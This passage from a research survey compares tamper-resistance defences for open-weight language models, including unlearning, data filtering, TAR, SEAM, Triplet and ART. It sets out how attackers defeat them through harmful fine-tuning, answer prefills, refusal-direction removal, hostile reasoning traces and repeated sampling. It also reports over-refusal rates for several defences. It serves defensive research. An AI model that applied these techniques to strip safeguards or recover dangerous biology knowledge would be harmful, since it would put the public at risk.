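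They also used BECON to protect unlearning. Zephyr-7B, a chat model, answered about 26% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly after ordinary unlearning, which is close to guessing. Fine-tuning on 60 samples of the removed material raised its accuracy to 63%. Sixty samples can't teach a model a field of biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. With BECON added, the same attack raised accuracy only to 36%.

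### Filtering the knowledge out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats in the first place. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed text related to these threats from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

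The filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted the terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects, and the list was then checked further. This stage takes little computation and clears more than 90% of the data. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

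The researchers compared two filters. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of training but uses the classifier in a final phase on higher-quality data.

Choosing the longest answer to every WMDP biology question scores 46%, so a model's score can overstate what it knows. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test in which the model never sees the options together and has to assign the highest probability to the right one.

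| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They still scored above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because good guessing still helps on some questions. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out.

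O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the filtered models resisted throughout. They compared these models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking (their name for representation rerouting), with and without latent adversarial training. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences.

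Harmless fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that models with circuit breaking are unwilling to use dangerous knowledge, while filtered models are unable to. When trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking quickly lost their protection, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions stayed the same. The Wikipedia text had nothing to do with biological threats, so the models with circuit breaking must already have had the knowledge.

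An attack of ten thousand steps is still modest. Its 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training data, and it took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP material cost over $200,000 to produce, and it is a fairly harmless substitute for the information a real attacker would need.

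### Which behaviours filtering can prevent

Filtering works for only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge. Researchers still disagree about why some filtered models resist fine-tuning for so long.

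Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to give durable protection, but filtering for simple tendencies or narrow topics doesn't. They add that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that most developers have published too little about their filters for anyone to explain such differences.

Replacing the missing knowledge with false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the removed papers with errors and added the results to the training data. The models then learned the real material slightly more slowly, but their test scores often rose, perhaps because they still learned from the false papers how biologists write.

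### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker can write a reasoning trace that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. TAR, SEAM and BECON offer no special protection against this, because they interfere with an attacker's training and this attack requires no training. Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from models protected by TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning.

An attacker can't use an opening or a line of reasoning to draw out facts that a model never learned, but can write those facts into the trace. O'Brien and colleagues tested something close to this by having a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subjects, then putting each question to the models with and without its abstract. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract and well with it, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability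 to read and use them.

The test placed the abstracts in the prompt, not in a reasoning trace, and the models had not been trained to reason or converse. The result should still apply to traces, because a model reads the prompt and the trace as one token sequence. Putting the information in a trace may even work better. In Peng and colleagues' mathematics test, a weak model did much better when it continued from a stronger model's reasoning, so a trace can pass on problem-solving as well as facts.

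How much this helps an attacker depends on what the model adds. Someone who already has complete instructions gains little by pasting them into a model, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tools directly. The danger is greater when the attacker has the right papers but can't interpret or combine them. The abstract test doesn't measure how much a model helps with that, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract.

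Circuit breaking covers part of this gap. It scrambles the model's processing of text on the target subject, wherever the text comes from, and models with this defence often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on the model's activations, and may have helped slightly against fine-tuning.

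None of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract provides information that the filtering kept out of the training data.

### The cost to ordinary use

The four methods differ widely in what they cost honest users. The benchmarks also differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

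| Method | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, against dangerous knowledge | MMLU outside the restricted subject, average of three versions | 67.9% | 57.3% |
| TAR, for refusal | Conversation quality, out of 10 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| SEAM | Average of four benchmarks | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| BECON | Average of the same four benchmarks | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Strong filter | Average of four other benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% |
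| Weak filter | Average of four other benchmarks | 56.1% | 57.9% |

TAR's loss of 10.6 points is large for a model of this size. Developers can reduce it by giving less weight to tamper resistance. In the biosecurity version, lowering that weight from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised the average score on dangerous knowledge after an attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

BECON reduced performance only slightly on average, but that average combines a drop from 76.3% to 71.7% on a science test with a gain on a truthfulness test. SEAM's reductions were small throughout, and its model wrongly refused 16% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 24% for the original model.

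These methods mostly leave harmless training possible, which matters because many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them. After training on economics texts, a TAR model's economics score rose by 5 points and little of the dangerous knowledge returned. BECON's model learned news classification better than the original model did, but school mathematics less well (16.0% against 18.2%).

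The risk is greater for honest users whose data touch on the protected subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that training on such data could make a TAR model perform poorly. SEAM could cause similar trouble for a company that trains a content filter on examples of harmful text, because its effect doesn't depend on why someone is training the model.

Filtering pretraining data removes legitimate knowledge along with the dangerous kind. In one test set, only 44% of the documents the word list flagged were about the target subjects. A vaccine researcher would have to supply the missing material, by fine-tuning or in the prompt. Developers also have to choose the subjects before pretraining, since filtering can't change a model that has already been trained. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that overlap closely with useful ones, as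 offensive hacking does with defensive cybersecurity.

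## Cross-tests: defences against attacks they were not built for

The developers of a defence usually choose the first attacks on it. They tune it against the threat they designed it for, and they have little reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from Casper and colleagues' review. Papers on tamper resistance often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when other teams attack them, the best defences survive only several hundred.

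A cross-test evaluates a defence using attackers who didn't build it, or a kind of attack it wasn't built for. This helps show whether the defence offers real protection or only does well because the test closely matches its training. Cross-tests can be unfair to a defence, because testers sometimes have to rebuild it from its paper and many are promoting a method of their own. In the seven-defence comparison of weight edits, for example, a rebuilt version of ReFAT did worse than no defence.

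### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two defences against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise. They tested the models the defences' developers had released, mostly with attacks those developers said the defences could withstand.

The RepNoise developers' code always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The published result was within the range of the new ones, so it was accurate, but it described a single run. An attacker can keep the best of several runs. If an attack works one time in three, five attempts succeed at least once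 with probability

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

The original paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), had reported this sensitivity in an appendix. With the same settings, the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one seed but broke in one pass with another. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same instability in their three-seed comparison, where the share of harmful answers ranged from 15.7% to 44.4% for RepNoise but only from 24.6% to 27.5% for BECON.

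TAR's results varied in a similar way. Its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance only to attacks of hundreds of steps in the published version of their paper, so the two groups disagree less than they first appear to.

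### What else changed the verdict on TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. In those attacks, the first training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A steadier version of the same attack avoided this and consistently recovered most of the knowledge. Understanding how the defence worked therefore helped the testers more than trying many attacks at random would have.

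Scores also depended on the format of the test questions. TAR's first released version scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, which is the level of guessing. When the testers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, so the knowledge was there before any attack. A second version, which the developers released after fixing a problem in their training data, no longer showed this jump. But it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is.

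The damage extended well beyond biology:

| Test | Llama-3-8B, original | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

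The model's score on MMLU, the test TAR's developers had emphasized, fell by about 10 points. Its mathematics scores show that it can hardly solve school problems any more. The last two rows are more surprising, because a safeguard against weapons knowledge made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests. Training for one kind of safety may have overwritten some of the model's existing refusal training.

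RepNoise and TAR were both supposed to remove harmful information from models. To check whether they had, the researchers fine-tuned the defended models on data that didn't contain that information. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and training on material that TAR was meant to preserve restored much of the TAR model's weapons knowledge, so neither defence had removed the information.

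Their last criticism concerns averages. TAR's developers had reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and those two broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% accuracy and two restore it to 65%. The mean is then

(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 30.6%

which looks like success, although anyone who tries one of the two gets the knowledge back.

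Qi, Wei and colleagues compare such defences to safes, and don't conclude that the defences are worthless. Some safes are rated to survive 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of tools. A developer could make a similar claim about a model if they specified the tools and the time.

### TamperBench

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, applies the same attacks and measurements to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Six of its nine kinds of tampering are malicious fine-tuning, and two are fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken safety by accident. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs.

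For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The testers discarded any that reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by more than a tenth, so a model that started at 45% could not fall below 40.5%. From the rest, they kept the configuration with the highest harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the accuracy limit, the search sometimes picked models that complied with every request but had lost most of their abilities. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

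Every model had at least one attack that raised its harm score above 0.74. On 14 of the 21 models, the strongest attack was a form of fine-tuning that also trains the model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak. Smaller tests on larger models gave no sign that larger models are more resistant. Under one harmful fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harm score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

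The February abstract named a defence called Triplet as a leading method. A later version of the paper, which calls the defence CRL, gives full results that are much less favourable to it.

### How Triplet works and how far it held

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) extended circuit breaking into a defence called Triplet. Circuit breaking pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original values but doesn't specify where they should go. Triplet gathers them into one cluster, away from the activations on harmless text, so that the model gives much the same reply, such as a refusal, to every harmful request.

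Let h be the original model's activation on a harmful request and answer, and h′ the new model's. Let b and b′ be the same for a harmless pair, and let c be the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. With d as a distance, the two main terms are

L(harmful) = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

L(harmless) = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + m)

The margin m, set separately for each term, is how much closer the activation must be to its target than to the place it should avoid. If m is 1 and a harmful activation lies 3 units from the cluster's centre and 2 from its old position, the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If training moves the activation to 1 unit from the centre and 5 from its old position, the result is 1 − 5 + 1 = −3, and the loss becomes 0 because negative results count as 0. The full loss is a weighted sum of these two terms and a third that keeps the model's predictions on harmless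 text close to the original model's.

Plain harmful requests make poor training examples because most models already refuse them. Simko and colleagues therefore train a small attack module inside the model to produce harmful answers, and use the resulting activations as harder examples. They report that on Llama-3-8B this reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's input representations from 29% to 5%, and that of an attack that optimizes the text of the request from 14% to 0%.

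TamperBench mostly tests fine-tuning instead. The table gives harm scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Version | Harmless fine-tuning, average | Malicious tampering, average | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Triplet | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Triplet gave some protection against accidents and almost none against an attacker. This is unsurprising, because its loss controls where activations lie with the released weights and has no term for where they move when someone trains the model further. Two of Triplet's developers also worked on TamperBench, so hostility to the method probably doesn't explain the poor result.

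TAR lowered the score for the strongest attack by 0.12, but the defended model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the defended model still scored only 24% when a language model graded the content. The other published defences (ReFAT, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training) generally failed to reduce harm.

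TAR's measured effectiveness depends on the judge. The main scores came from GPT-4o-mini. A smaller judge trained for the task gave TAR an average of 0.41 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.70 for Triplet and 0.76 for the undefended model. By that measure, TAR would be a substantial defence, but it reduces the model's ability too much to be useful.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three 8-billion-parameter models. Triplet, Booster and two other defences left the harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models with chat training. Two more defences cut MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to below 10% but still left most of the harm. TAR reduced average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

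Several of these methods were designed for a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips a few harmful examples into a hosted fine-tuning service. Against a short attack in which 2% of the examples were harmful, a tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought the score below 0.82 on any model, with or without tuning. Booster may therefore be worth using on a hosted service, where the company controls the length of training, but its success against the short attack is little evidence that it would protect downloaded weights.

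### Fine-tuning defences against simpler attacks

TamperBench's nine attacks did not include prefills or direction removal. Kuo and colleagues tested both on models they trained themselves with TAR and SEAM, defences meant to make harmful fine-tuning either fail or ruin the model. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails first and AdvBench second.

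| Defence | No attack | Prefill | Direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% / 5% | 20% / 10% | 85% / 97% | 86% / 99% |
| SEAM | 2% / 0% | 6% / 7% | 73% / 96% | 73% / 88% |
| TAR | 5% / 4% | 9% / 13% | 26% / 62% | 28% / 43% |

Across the benchmarks and models, the reported share of requests answered harmfully rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The TAR model is an exception to the 10% figure, because it answered 29% of the requests on a third benchmark harmfully before any attack.

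Direction removal accounted for most of the attacks' success. The prefill had modest success, but it was a single generic opening, not adapted to the model or the request, so this is weak evidence that the defences resist prefills. Combining the attacks raised the success rate considerably on some smaller models. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, it rose from 41% with direction removal alone to 80% with both. On the larger TAR model, however, adding the prefill made direction removal less successful on AdvBench.

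These rates are for a persistent attacker, since a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 variations of the edit worked on it. With a single variation, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR, hardly more than TAR's 5% without an attack.

TAR therefore held up better than SEAM, but it is unclear by how much. In a later experiment on the same model and benchmark, direction removal succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. On HarmBench, the paper reports a rate of 33% for TAR in one table and 77% in another. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score more, from 68.0% to 47.4%, compared with 63.0% for SEAM, and a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

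*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard and a model whose developers built safety into pretraining. Harmful answers increased substantially when the testers combined a malicious system prompt with a prefill, or when they suppressed refusal inside the model.

The likely reason is that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

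### Adding direction removal to training

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which simulates direction removal during training. In each step, the program computes a refusal direction at every layer and removes the one whose loss makes harmful answers most likely. It then measures how readily the edited copy produces harmful text, and updates the original weights to make that text less likely. If CE is the usual prediction loss, the two terms are

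L(edited) = −log( CE(edited model, harmful text) + ε )

L(normal) = CE(original model, safe text)

The small number ε keeps the logarithm finite. L(edited) falls as the edited model gets worse at predicting harmful text. L(normal) preserves the unedited model's behaviour. ART resembles TAR but simulates direction removal instead of a fine-tuning attack. Developers can add ART to other defences. The next table shows attack success rates on Gemma-3-1B before and after adding ART.

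| Defence | Prefill | Direction removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% → 5% | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 16% → 2% | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 4% → 1% | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

Kuo and colleagues report an overall gain of 10–20%. The gain was larger on the model without another defence, but about half of the requests to that model still succeeded after direction removal. Adding ART also made that model refuse 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none. Adding ART to TAR instead reduced wrong refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

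On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ART alone lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65% but did not lower that of fine-tuning, which stayed at about 77%. TAR and ART together lowered the rates to 67% for direction removal and 43% for fine-tuning. This was the best balance among the defences tested, but both rates were still far above the undefended model's 13% without an attack.

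The reduction in prefill success doesn't carry over to every model. In the seven-defence comparison, ART tripled the harm from prefills on Qwen2.5-7B.

### An audit of defences for reasoning models

The cross-tests by Kuo and Hossain either used models without reasoning traces or didn't attack the trace. Ri and colleagues examined whether defences made for reasoning models help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and whether they make it deliberate more.

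Three of the nine chosen methods act while the model reasons. SafePath adds a short safety statement at the start of the trace, PSR periodically pauses the model for self-reflection, and SafeRemind inserts reminders where the model seems about to commit to a decision. The other six change the model through training. STAR-1, R1-ACT and SafeKey use written examples of safety reasoning, ThinkSafe uses safe traces the model itself produced, and RAPO and STAIR use rewards or preferences that favour better safety reasoning.

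The table gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate. The researchers used the same difficult requests as in their other experiments, so both rates are higher than they would be in everyday use.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
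| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

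No method lowered both the harmful-answer rate and the over-refusal rate on any of these three models. On Phi-4-Reasoning, the three inference-time methods cut harmful answers by about 15 points but raised over-refusal by more than 30. On gpt-oss-20b, training with STAR-1 or SafeKey nearly tripled harmful answers, perhaps because it replaced some of the policy reasoning that OpenAI had trained into the model.

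Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one error for the other. This slightly understates the benefit of RAPO on Qwen3-8B, where it reduced harmful answers by 52 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 29. With both errors weighted equally, the average error rate fell from about 46% to 35%. But RAPO made both errors more common on Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, so a developer can't rely on the gain.

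To measure deliberation, the researchers again counted the switches between refusal and compliance in each trace, and how many of them significantly changed the likely answer. Inference-time methods reduced these counts in 22 of 24 comparisons. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, the fourth model in the audit, both counts fell by more than 60% with each of the three methods. The inserted safety text seems to push the model towards refusal early, and the model then continues towards refusal.

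The effect of training depended on where the example traces came from. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, kept the outcome predictable from the first token and reduced both kinds of switch. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, made the outcome less predictable at the first token, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11. They also reduced the total number of switches, but left most of the ones that mattered. Neither group consistently produced more of them.

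The number of switches is only a rough measure of deliberation. A model could deliberate carefully without switching, and a model that has learned to recognize harm sooner would switch less often. The audit's evidence on the two error rates is therefore stronger than its evidence on deliberation.

The audit doesn't cover RECAP or activation consistency training (ACT), which is a different method from R1-ACT. Its results can't be assumed to apply to RECAP, because RECAP rewards a model for changing course after bad reasoning, which is close to the behaviour that Ri and colleagues found missing. ACT aims to fix the decision to refuse before reasoning starts, so more deliberation wouldn't show that it had worked. In the audit's main experiments, each model also wrote its own trace, so the results don't show how well any of the nine methods works against a hostile trace.

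### Results by kind of attack

The table below combines these cross-tests with the earlier experiments. "Held" means little harm got through in any of the tests. "Partly held" means the defence reduced harm, but unevenly across models, attacks or testers. "Failed" means it made little difference or made things worse. "Untested" means the developers left the attack out of their experiments, and a dash means there is no result in any of the studies named so far. An asterisk marks a result that comes only from the people who developed or adapted the defence.

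The hostile-trace column has the fewest results. No defence held against more than one kind of attack. Any-Depth Alignment's results apply only while someone keeps its check running, and the data-filtering result concerns knowledge of biological threats, not refusal.

| Defence | Hostile trace | Answer prefill | Direction removal | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training on answers | Untested | Partly held | Untested | Failed* |
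| RECAP | Partly held | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| ACT | Held* | Partly held | Untested | Untested |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Untested | Held* | Untested | Partly held* |
| ReFAT | — | Failed | Partly held | Failed |
| DeepRefusal | — | Held* | Partly held* | Untested |
| INSEP | Untested | Partly held* | Partly held* | Failed* |
| ART | — | Partly held | Partly held | Failed* |
| Triplet | — | — | — | Failed |
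| TAR | — | Partly held | Partly held | Partly held |
| SEAM | — | Partly held | Failed | Partly held |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Untested | — | — | Held* |

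## Theory: what can and cannot be guaranteed

A proof could cover every attack of a given kind, not just the ones somebody has tested. But most existing proofs about open-weight safeguards show limits on what a developer can promise.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request independently produces a harmful answer with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. At least one succeeds with probability

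1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

One of the models that Peng and colleagues trained with RECAP gave harmful answers to 1.92% of requests after an unsafe prefill. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 36 attempts, and about an 86% chance in 100.

But 1.92% is an average over 313 requests, and p belongs to a single request. The same average can arise in very different ways:

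| How the failures are spread | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 36 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1.92% of the time | 1.9% | 50% | 86% |
| 60 requests fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1.9% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 requests always fail, the rest never | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

A test with one answer per request can't distinguish these cases, because each produces about six harmful answers. The first row is the worst case, since for a given average, the most requests break when failures are spread evenly. Real failures cluster on particular requests, so putting a benchmark average into the formula overstates how many requests will break and understates the risk for those particular requests.

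Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against earlier data on 159 harmful requests to several well-known models. The formula held for each request separately. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, usually following a power law:

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

When most requests have broken, the left side is roughly the share that have not. If b = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share. It falls slowly because some requests have a very small p and take far more attempts to break than the others. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request broke within the available attempts.

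Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the result of many attempts from a few. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large n and N, this gives

share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

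Risk grows faster when α is larger. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that treats each request's measured success rate as exact. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had broken 93% of requests and the other 75%.

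The Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually get a harmful answer if it is repeated enough times, but no finite test can confirm this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plainly worded harmful requests 100 times each, with ordinary sampling. One judge found no harmful answers when each request was tried once, but over 100 attempts it found at least one for half of the requests. An informal manual check lowered that share to about 42%. The judge found no harmful answers to the other half, but 100 clean answers to a request only rule out a harmful-answer probability p above about 3% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

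Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and the model gives 100 answers to each request, 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer, even if the model never fails. In the same experiment, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as broken, partly because it counted incoherent text as compliance.

A developer who wanted to promise less than a 1% chance of harm over 10,000 attempts at a request would need the chance of harm on each attempt to be below about one in a million. Showing this by testing would take roughly three million answers to that request, none of them harmful. The result would hold only for the tested sampling settings.

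### Why refusal training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues observed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* derives an explanation for this from how models learn.

Training on an example refusal reduces −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This pushes up the model's score for the token with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01 before this training, the strength is 0.99. Once the refusal has begun, the model may already give the next token a probability of 0.95, so the strength is only 0.05. Training therefore mainly changes the probabilities of the tokens that start the refusal.

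In the formal version, the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than

C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's scores respond to its weights. The paper applies this to ordinary fine-tuning and to a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In both, the later tokens contribute little at the start of training.

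The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the paper describes values of around 0.5 as already high, since many words could continue a refusal. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which is no restriction. The theory explains why training would favour the opening, but it doesn't prove that real models must end up shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallowness to weak training signals at later positions.

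The same reasoning suggests why recovery training helps. A refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening, so training on its first words again pushes the model strongly toward refusing. This happens only at the positions where the training examples place a refusal, which may be why the protection weakens elsewhere.

### How deep refusal would have to reach

In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask how much training would make refusal permanent. They call a model safely aligned if the probability of harmful output is at most ε for every possible input. This is much stricter than requiring a good benchmark average, because a single input that exceeds ε violates it.

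They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the text so far. A refusal state is absorbing if the model never leaves it, and δ-absorbing if it leaves with a probability of at most δ. Each training step strengthens refusal, but by a factor γ less than the step before. According to their theorem, if the steps are large enough, refusal becomes δ-absorbing once the number of steps T satisfies

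T > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log(γ) − 1

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the right side is about 64.6, so 65 steps are enough. In the worked example, the model initially stays in refusal with probability 0.7, which rises to about 0.77 after one step and 0.84 after two.

These are steps in an abstract table of probabilities, and nobody knows how they correspond to updates of a real model's weights. The example is also technically flawed, because applying its update rule for all 65 steps would push the probability of staying in refusal above 1.4. Kao and colleagues rescale the numbers in their simulations to prevent this, but the theorem's formula doesn't include the rescaling.

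A more serious problem for open-weight models is that the theorem assumes a model will keep refusing once it has refused. An attacker who can write in the model's turn can add text after the refusal, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long refusal. The theorem therefore excludes the attack that a guarantee would most need to cover.

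The experiments with real models are small. On Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without safety training, 0.46 with refusals placed deeper in the answer, and 0.61 with a new way of rearranging the training examples. The scores came from a 1-billion-parameter judge model. Even the best score is far from what a small ε would require.

### Slowing the attacker's training

BECON and similar defences are designed to slow harmful fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any such delay can be guaranteed.

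The delay comes from curvature. For a loss of ½Lθ², whose curvature is L, one update at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηL, and training diverges if η is greater than 2/L. Raising L from 1 to 1,000,000 lowers the limit on the attacker's learning rate from 2 to 0.000002, which almost stops progress in flatter directions.

The SpecDef method raises the curvature by changing the weights without changing the model's outputs. At high enough strength, it made every attempt to retrain a Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on dangerous biology diverge within a few steps. General test scores changed by at most about one point. But the method also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

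The paper then proves that an attacker can undo this. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by raising the largest singular value of the weight matrices, which is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. If the defender raises this value to M, an attacker can bring it down to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times as large. A value of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender can keep raising M, but the model size the attacker needs to bring it back to a given level grows only with the logarithm of M.

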